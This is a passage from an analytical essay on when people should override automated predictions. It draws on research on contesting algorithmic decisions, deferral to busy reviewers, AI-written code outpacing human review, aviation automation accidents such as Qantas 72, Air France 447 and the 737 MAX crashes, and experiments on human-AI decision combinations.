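People harmed by a decision can also challenge it themselves. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that giving people an adequate way to do this undercuts the efficiency expected from automation. The paper covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about them, such as whether to grant bail, a loan or life insurance.

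Errors can enter an automated prediction system at any stage, from data preparation to deployment, so some decisions will be wrong. To contest one, a person needs an explanation of the result, access to the data about them, and details of the model. Staff then have to review the appeal and correct the decision. Explaining and reviewing a complex model's decisions takes considerable work, yet developers sell these systems on the promise of removing that work. Wang and colleagues note that the lender Upstart claimed to fully automate more than 75% of its loan decisions, and that the makers of Velogica, a life-insurance tool, claimed that people assessed fewer than 5% of applications.

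Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, and none seemed to them to offer adequate means of contesting a decision, though for some, including Velogica, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They suggest that the overhead of providing such means may be the reason. They also point to the Netherlands, where the use of an algorithm led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data. The parents had no effective recourse, and the scandal led the government to resign.

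The paper doesn't measure what adequate appeals would cost, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would remain. Arkansas offers a rough guide: the 196 appeals there equalled about 2% of the 8,800 people in the programme. If 2% of the people behind a million decisions appeal and each appeal takes an hour, the institution needs 12.5 reviewers, about a quarter of the 52 it would need to check every decision. Appeals would take as much reviewer time as checking every decision only if about 8.3% of people appealed.

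This supports the reply that only some cases need review, but a low appeal rate can also mean that people, like the Arkansas claimants with cerebral palsy, don't know they have grounds to appeal. Better explanations would probably produce more appeals. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that the volume and time of review depend on how adequate the process is, and an institution can't assume that a good process would draw as few appeals as a poor one.

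The time needed for explanation depends partly on the choice of model, however. If staff spent two minutes explaining each of the million decisions, the explanations alone would take about 21 reviewers, whereas a system that uses a simple formula can print its reasons on the decision letter. Wang and colleagues propose simpler, interpretable models as one remedy. They cite FICO, the credit-scoring company, which kept simpler regression models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better.

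The second reply is that one system-level override can cover many cases. As with the diabetes omission in Arkansas, an hour spent on one appeal can lead to a correction for everyone with the same problem, so contesting a shared fault takes little time per person. This requires the institution to look for a common cause instead of just settling the appeal. It doesn't help the amputee, whose misleading form was an individual problem. Errors like that need a separate review for each person, so the conflict that Wang and colleagues describe remains.

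### Deferral when reviewers are busy

An institution can also choose cases for review itself, but under the deferral rules in the previous section, the same penalty applies to every handover, however many cases are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows why the backlog matters on social networks. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, which is 4 million posts per reviewer each month, or roughly eight for every second of working time.

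Platforms commonly remove posts above one harm score, keep those below another, and send the ones in between to people. Because these limits are fixed, reviewers get too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. People view a post for only a limited period, so a late review prevents little harm. In simulations, their rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

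Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to an expert. Their best rule resembles Chow's, with the fixed cost of a handover replaced by one that includes the extra waiting it causes. The rule defers an answer when its chance of being right is below

1 − M(b)/cₑ,

where cₑ is the cost of a wrong answer and M(b) is the cost of adding a case when b are already waiting. In their main tests a wrong answer costs 1, a handover 0.25, and each round of waiting 0.03, and the expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds. Under those settings, their formula implies that the system never defers an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when nobody is waiting. As the backlog grows, the limit falls, and questions that would have gone to the expert on a quiet day get the machine's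 answer.

The system must also learn how far to trust the model's confidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. This agreement score was almost useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, a small model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Rules that trusted the score without adjusting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning rule.

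Learning is difficult because the system gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question. This is the selective labels problem again. After a few lucky early answers, the system can overestimate its accuracy and stop deferring, so it no longer collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues reduce this risk by treating the model as less accurate than its record suggests until enough reviews have accumulated.

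In both models, the reviewer always finds the right answer. This rules out the false overrides that can make review harmful, so the models show how to ration reviewers but not whether reviewers help. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting a person's accuracy change with the work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most deferral methods that respect workload limits still learn from a fixed set of past data, so they can't adjust assignments as new results show who is good at what.

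Human reviewers ration their attention too. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of making other tasks wait, κ is how effectively review removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread. In one illustration, making risky drafts more common lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer who follows this rule is using limited time sensibly, yet drafts with a 30% chance of error now pass without a check.

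### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

Human review has been measured in software development, where a programmer submits each change as a pull request and a colleague usually reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Reviewers of AI-written code have the same task as reviewers of predictions, which is to stop bad output before it takes effect, though the code isn't a prediction in the sense used here.

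He et al. studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Their more conservative estimate of the increase due to AI is 1.46 times.

| | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
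|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. The total amount of careful review increased, but it covered a much smaller share of the output.

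The waiting times fit the queueing theory. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all changes, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more changes bypassed careful human review.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes how staff time limits review. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the output gets checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If output doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 40%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which gives firms a reason to release unverified output.

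Less review did not visibly damage the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more common after AI-written changes once He and colleagues adjusted for authors being busier overall. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers replaced them well. But these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain, so they are better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

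The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Developers also chose when to adopt AI. The review figures are simple trends without a comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the decline in human review came from pressure on reviewers and how much from the company's decision to let software approve changes.

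## Automation surprises in aviation accident investigations

Airline accidents provide unusually detailed evidence on overrides made under time pressure. Flight recorders log what the automation and the crew did second by second, and public investigators then spend years reconstructing the rest.

### How a surprise arises

Crews often can't decide whether to override the automation because they don't know what it is doing. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots. Its idea of an automation surprise, which builds on *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), includes cases in which the automation fails to do something the crew expected.

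An automation surprise begins when the crew's understanding of the automation's settings stops matching the actual settings, before anyone notices. One cause is mode confusion, in which a pilot acts as though the system were in a different mode. On early Airbus A320s, for example, entering "33" commanded a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in another. The system can also change mode on its own, in response to a sensor reading or an earlier input.

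Woods and Sarter found that crews usually notice such a mismatch from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from their displays, for instance when it flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then, they have less time to correct it. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without a new instruction, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next.

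Pilots in these studies asked questions such as "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Only the last is about overriding the automation. A crew that can't answer the first two has the authority to intervene but doesn't know enough about what the automation is doing, or why, to oversee it effectively.

Woods and Sarter add that the work of managing automation increases when crews have the least attention to spare. The more unusual the situation and the faster it develops, the more a crew must monitor, communicate and work out. If the automation is hard to question or redirect, managing it takes up most of their attention.

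### Why reliable automation makes overriding harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people may be badly prepared to take over from automation. She wrote mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including rare emergencies.

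Operators lose practice first when a system is automated. Bainbridge reports that experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may handle the controls like a beginner. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, which take more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

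Operators also lose track of the present state of the process. Someone who controls a plant by hand builds up expectations about what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form these expectations. A person who has to take over in seconds has only minimal information to work with.

Monitoring doesn't solve either problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that when little happens on a display, even motivated people can't pay attention to it for more than about half an hour. She also sees a contradiction in automating decisions because a computer makes them better than a person, then asking a person to check them. At most, the person can judge whether the result looks acceptable.

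In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control, simulator practice and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing fault by compensating for it. She thought failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which people rarely need to correct, may require the most spending on their training.

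The paper makes a short argument with few measurements of its own, so it predicts a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is. (Evidence on skill loss among doctors who use AI in endoscopy is discussed with the screening trials.) Four airliner accidents test parts of the paper's argument.

### Qantas 72: an override that had no effect for two seconds

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send out false readings. These units supply the flight computers with figures such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, reconstructs how the computers came to infer a stall that wasn't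 happening:

1. The computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two.
2. When the first unit produced a brief false value, or spike, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value of 2.3 degrees for 1.2 seconds.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present at the moment those 1.2 seconds ended. The computers accepted it and averaged it with the second unit's correct 2.3 degrees, which gave about 26.
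4. Two protective functions responded to this figure by moving the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Together they ordered 10 degrees of nose-down movement.

The nose dropped abruptly, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but Airbus's simulations indicate that his input did not affect the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and this time his input had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

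In the two minutes and one second between the first false data and the first dive, the autopilot disconnected and the crew got contradictory warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. The captain noticed that his display disagreed with the other instruments and flew by those instead. He successfully overrode the false information, but this didn't stop the flight computers from using it.

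To keep the faulty unit's false angles from the flight computers, the crew would have had to switch off the unit's air data function. The unit labelled the angles as valid and never produced the fault message that would have prompted the crew to switch it off. None of the many messages they did receive indicated a problem with the flight controls. After the first dive, one flight computer detected a discrepancy in its own commands and handed control of the elevators to another. The second computer processed the angles in the same way and commanded the second dive.

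Airbus had designed the system to tolerate a faulty unit and had put it through peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations, but nobody had thought of spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB judged that tests would not realistically have included that pattern unless someone already knew about the problem. This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. At 20,000 flight hours per career, about one pilot in 1,400 would experience such a dive, so no pilot could have learned to handle it from experience.

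The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. It is less clear that their override prevented a crash, because the first nose-down command lasted under two seconds and the investigators thought a worse outcome very unlikely. For a lasting fix, Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one unit could no longer affect it.

### Air France 447: a handover the crew did not understand

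Another A330 crashed into the Atlantic eight months later, on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. This time the automation detected the unreliable data. As Lacagnina describes in *Sustained Stall*, the flight control system rejected the data, disengaged the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The system had deferred to a human, who had to start flying by hand at night, in turbulence, without a reliable airspeed reading.

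According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, while the captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds of the callout that speed data had been lost. The other told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose for a while. Valid speed data returned to the left-hand display after 29 seconds.

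At 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began. The flying pilot selected full thrust and raised the nose again. By the time the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The false inference here was mainly the crew's. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's conclusion that the pilots failed to diagnose the stall and so took none of the actions that could have ended it. The controls let them lower the nose without using a special switch. They also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known pitch and thrust instead of following the speed display. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for it.

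The stall warning made the stall harder to diagnose. As the aircraft slowed and fell, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall continued. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. A confused crew could easily have thought that pushing the nose down, which was the right action, had caused the alarm.

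The pilots also had a second automated prompt, the flight director, which draws bars on the display to show which way to steer. These bars disappeared and came back during the emergency. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) suggests that the pilot followed the bars when they indicated a climb. But the recorder hadn't captured what the flight director displayed, so investigators had to reconstruct it from other data. The reconstruction makes automation bias plausible, but it can't establish what the pilot was looking at.

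The case fits Bainbridge's argument about practice, with the qualification that recent practice helps only if it covers the situation in which a person will have to take over. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, but the BEA found that neither had trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude, where an airliner handles differently. The flying pilot's listed stall training dated from 2004.

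### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: pilots as the backup for one sensor

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. In some steep manoeuvres this made the nose rise more readily, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface of the tail.

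The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traced the error to a repaired sensor that engineers had fitted the day before. The reading indicated that the nose was dangerously high, so MCAS began to push it down.

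The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. They could turn the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS, but the system could act again five seconds after they let go. They could also flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain used the first method more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed back less each time, and the aircraft dived into the sea within 12 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

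Each of the captain's inputs was a case-level override that cancelled one action of the predictor, which then repeated the error. Only the cutout switches gave him a system-level override. To use them, he had to recognise that the stabiliser was running away while a stall warning shook his control column and messages showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It had also removed a familiar safeguard from earlier 737s, on which pulling back on the column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Pulling back did not stop MCAS.

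A faulty sensor is a foreseeable failure. Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation, and its safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct it. US guidance let the company assume they would react within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

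The pilot's reaction time matters because MCAS turned the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacts after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo, while one who takes ten has the full 2.5, with a much stronger nose-down tendency and probably a higher speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The test pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the accident crews did.

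After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so, but the aircraft was already flying fast with its nose trimmed down. With the motor disconnected, they had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which the force of the air made too stiff to move. About two and a half minutes later, they restored electric power. MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

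Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The NTSB and the BEA said that Ethiopia's investigators paid too little attention to them in their 2022 final report, including the failure to reduce engine thrust, which kept the speed high. Boeing's assumption was flawed either way, because the design depended on ordinary pilots diagnosing an unfamiliar fault and correcting it promptly every time, and the override described in the instructions issued after the first accident stopped working as speed increased.

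| Flight | False inference | Override available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The computers inferred a stall | Sidestick, with no effect at first; switching off the faulty air data function | 2 min 1 s from the first false data to the first dive |
| Air France 447 | The crew did not recognise a stall | Lowering the nose; the unreliable-airspeed procedure | 46 s from disconnection to continuous stall warning |
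| Lion Air 610 | MCAS inferred a dangerously high nose | Electric trim; cutout switches | Under 12 min for the whole flight |
| Ethiopian 302 | MCAS inferred a dangerously high nose | Electric trim; cutout switches, then a hand wheel that was too stiff | About 6 min for the whole flight |

The redesign the FAA approved in November 2020 relies less on pilots as a safeguard. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. The aircraft must also alert pilots when the sensors disagree, and pilots must train for MCAS failures in a simulator. The first change would have prevented both accidents without anyone having to recognise the fault, provided the second sensor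 was working.

### Überlingen: overriding advice that was correct

A crew can also cause an accident by acting against a correct prediction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that predicts collisions from signals exchanged between aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

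The only controller handling the area noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller couldn't see these instructions and repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

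The controller had less information than TCAS, because he didn't know about the manoeuvre it had just given the other aircraft. Controllers sometimes have information that TCAS lacks, as in the example of the professor's broken leg, but this was the reverse. The German investigators also found that the international rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew wasn't simply ignoring a clear rule.

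In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The case for removing pilots' discretion is stronger here than for most predictors, because each crew's safety depends on the other crew's obedience. If each crew disobeyed in 5% of encounters, independently of the other, at least one would disobey in nearly 10%. The exception lets pilots act on a decisive fact they know, such as a mountain in the way.

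### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot can override protections against stalling, steep banking and excessive stress on the airframe. Modern Airbus aircraft have hard limits that pilots can't exceed in normal operation, however hard they pull on the sidestick. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, where the controls become heavier near the limit but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

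Supporters of hard limits argue that a startled pilot has no time to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. With these limits, a crew that suddenly sees high ground ahead can pull fully back and get nearly the best climb the aircraft can safely achieve. Air France 447 supports this view, since the aircraft stalled only after the computers had withdrawn the normal stall protection. But they withdrew it because their speed data had become unreliable. Hard limits protect against pilots' errors only while the sensors work, and pilots may need to fly most skillfully when the protection is absent.

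Soft limits let the pilot respond to situations the designers didn't foresee. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and recovered from a dive by pulling harder than the structure was designed for. The aircraft was badly damaged, but it landed. Defenders of soft limits cite such cases because damaging the airframe is better than crashing. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard on human factors, similarly recommends that automated systems in general report their own failures and allow manual override.

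Qantas 72 is also evidence against limits that pilots cannot override, because the captain knew the aircraft was flying normally and the computers failed to detect this. However, an override would have saved less than two seconds, and the drop threw people about before any human could have prevented it. An override helps more when a false protection persists.

In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at the same value near Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the pilots could hold it level only by keeping the sidestick pulled back. They needed help from engineers on the ground to diagnose the problem and find a way to disable the automatic protection. They then switched off an air data unit, which removed the protection, and flew on to Munich.

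Comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates wouldn't settle the matter, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training. The condition for a net gain can be applied to each limit by asking whether pilots who want to exceed it are usually right, and how much harm they do if they are wrong. Pilots who want to exceed the stall limit will seldom be right while the sensors work. That favours a hard limit with a quick, well-rehearsed way to switch it off when the sensors fail, which neither the Qantas nor the Lufthansa crew had.

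### The overrides that investigators do not see

Testing that condition requires the catch rate and the false-override rate, and neither can be calculated from accident reports. Investigators study the flights on which crews failed to correct the automation in time. If a crew disconnects the autopilot and lands on schedule, the only record may be a note in the maintenance log, whether or not the autopilot was working properly.

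Successful overrides rarely come to light, and few people outside Lion Air would have heard of one on its aircraft if the plane hadn't crashed on its next flight, flight 610. On the earlier flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the same faulty sensor set off MCAS. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew flipped the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. The captain reported some of the warnings but didn't mention the runaway stabiliser or the switches. Engineers worked on the symptoms he had listed, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the faulty sensor still in place.

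Such successes can hide a design fault for years. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and training departments compensate for clumsy automation by adding cautionary notes, devising workarounds and avoiding certain features. Problems that appeared readily in their simulator studies appeared only occasionally in normal operations, mostly without consequences, and very rarely led to an accident. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) claims more broadly that few of the usual safety measures, including training, procedures and automation, would work if people could not vary what they do.

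Accident records therefore understate how often people help, but this doesn't show that people help on balance, because a crew's needless intervention is also missing from these records if the flight ends safely. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which breakdowns in human performance contributed to about 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps. Calculating an error rate from that figure would require knowing how many times pilots handled similar situations correctly.

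Hindsight distorts the accounts that do exist. An investigator knows which of a dozen alarms mattered, but the crew had to pick it out from the others. According to Woods and Sarter, reviewers who already know the outcome typically ask how anyone could have missed the vital clue. Accident reports are most reliable on the physical sequence of events and how the aircraft was controlled. They are less reliable on what a pilot believed, and least reliable on whether another crew would have done better.

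### The cost of keeping pilots available

The cost of human review in aviation depends largely on the number of pilots on board. An A330 needs two pilots, and Qantas 72 and Air France 447, both A330 flights, carried a third so that the others could rest. Airlines could save money through extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots take turns resting on a long flight, leaving one alone at the controls during the cruise. Using two pilots instead of three would cut flight-crew hours on such a flight by a third.

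Both accidents began in cruise while one pilot was away from the cockpit, and they show how long a resting pilot can take to return. On Air France 447, the captain came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already deep in a stall. On the Qantas flight, the first officer left for his break about a minute and a half before the data fault. He returned more than seven minutes after the fault began and more than five minutes after the first dive, which injured people throughout the cabin.

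A lone pilot at the controls would have had no second human opinion in the first few minutes of either emergency. A second opinion has limited value if the pilots don't act on it. On Air France 447, one copilot noticed the climb, asked for a descent and briefly took control, but the other copilot took it back almost at once. On the Lion Air flight from Bali, by contrast, a third person with no controls to handle was available while the crew worked out the fault.

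Automation can replace some of what a second pilot does. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for a small turboprop, can choose an airport and land there if the pilot is incapacitated, and a passenger can start it by pressing a button. It protects more against losing the pilot than against a false inference by the aircraft's systems. An airline that wants to remove a pilot therefore needs evidence about how often a lone pilot would become unable to fly and how often a second pilot now catches an error that the first pilot and the automation have missed. Accident investigations can describe the second kind of event in detail, but counting it requires records of ordinary flights.

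## Laboratory experiments on whether people override the right cases

In an experiment, unlike in an accident investigation, researchers know the right answer to every case, including those in which nothing went wrong. They can therefore count needless overrides as well as useful ones. They also control how often the predictor errs, so they can observe what people do when it fails.

### Judges who could see the formula's answer

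The earliest tests came from psychology, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed several of them in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In one, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges patients' scores on a personality test and asked whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, while a rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Goldberg later let judges see the rule's answer before they decided, and every judge would have done better by always following it.

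Leli and Filskov ran a similar test on the diagnosis of brain dysfunction. Their rule classified 83% of cases correctly, while two groups of clinicians who saw its result scored 68% and 75%.

These totals imply a minimum false-override rate. The better group finished eight points below the rule, so it must have overridden almost 10% of the rule's correct answers even if it caught none of the rule's errors. If it caught half of the errors, it overrode about 20% of the correct answers. The equivalent figures for the other group are 18% and 28%.

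Broader research supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues that Recht cites, found clinicians substantially more accurate than mechanical methods in only 6% to 16% of studies. Mechanical methods kept their advantage regardless of the type of task, the kind of judge or the judge's experience. But these studies compared clinicians' own predictions with a formula's, and did not test what happens when a clinician can correct a prediction already made.

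Goldberg's judges also saw only the test scores that the rule used. Nobody in such a task can discover the equivalent of a broken leg, because the experimenter gives judges no information that the rule lacks.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, so clinicians don't always do well when they have more information. An interview can reveal a decisive fact, but it can also leave the clinician with many impressions like those of Jones's clinician.

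### Combinations compared with the better party alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people could override the AI in most of the experiments.

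The meta-analysis compares tasks with different scoring by using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That average combines two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, with a g of 0.46 over the people, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people.

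An institution deciding whether to allow overrides needs to compare the combination of person and predictor with the predictor alone. Where the AI was stronger than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, so giving people the final say made decisions worse. Where people were stronger, it improved decisions, because the combination did better than people alone, who already did better than the AI.

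One set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they fixed any of its errors. With the birds, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have fixed at least 63% of its errors and spoiled at most 14% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but their data cannot show what the participants were thinking.

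The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because almost all the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The type of task explains some of this variation. Combinations showed a loss in performance on tasks where people chose between fixed options, the form most overrides take, and did better on tasks where people wrote or drew something.

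Newer studies have not settled whether the losses are shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's follow-up on generative AI (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) again found a loss of 0.35 relative to the better of the human or AI alone. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis.

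AI agents found and selected the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step, so individual entries may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of its 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether people improve on it. The other 91% can only show whether AI improves people's work.

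The experiments may also underestimate people's ability to override the right cases. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had little basis for deciding when to override.

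Ten of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers. Human-AI combinations scored slightly above the better of the human or the AI alone in conditions with feedback (0.12) and slightly below in those without it (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues call the statistical evidence for the overall difference tentative, and caution that it can't show feedback was the cause because no study experimentally varied whether participants received it.

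Their argument is convincing for errors that recur. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned over time to side with a better AI when the task gave them useful signals. But they were learning to override less, and people can't learn from feedback to recognise a fault that hasn't yet occurred.

### Heart sounds with failing advice

In the 2024 result, combinations of people and AI did best when the people were better at the task than the AI. Combinations may therefore help under distribution shift, if the predictor deteriorates and people don't. However, most of the experiments behind that result didn't have an AI that got worse while people were using it.

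*Confirmation bias* reports an earlier test by Liu and colleagues (2021), who gave human-AI teams three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did not outperform the AI alone.

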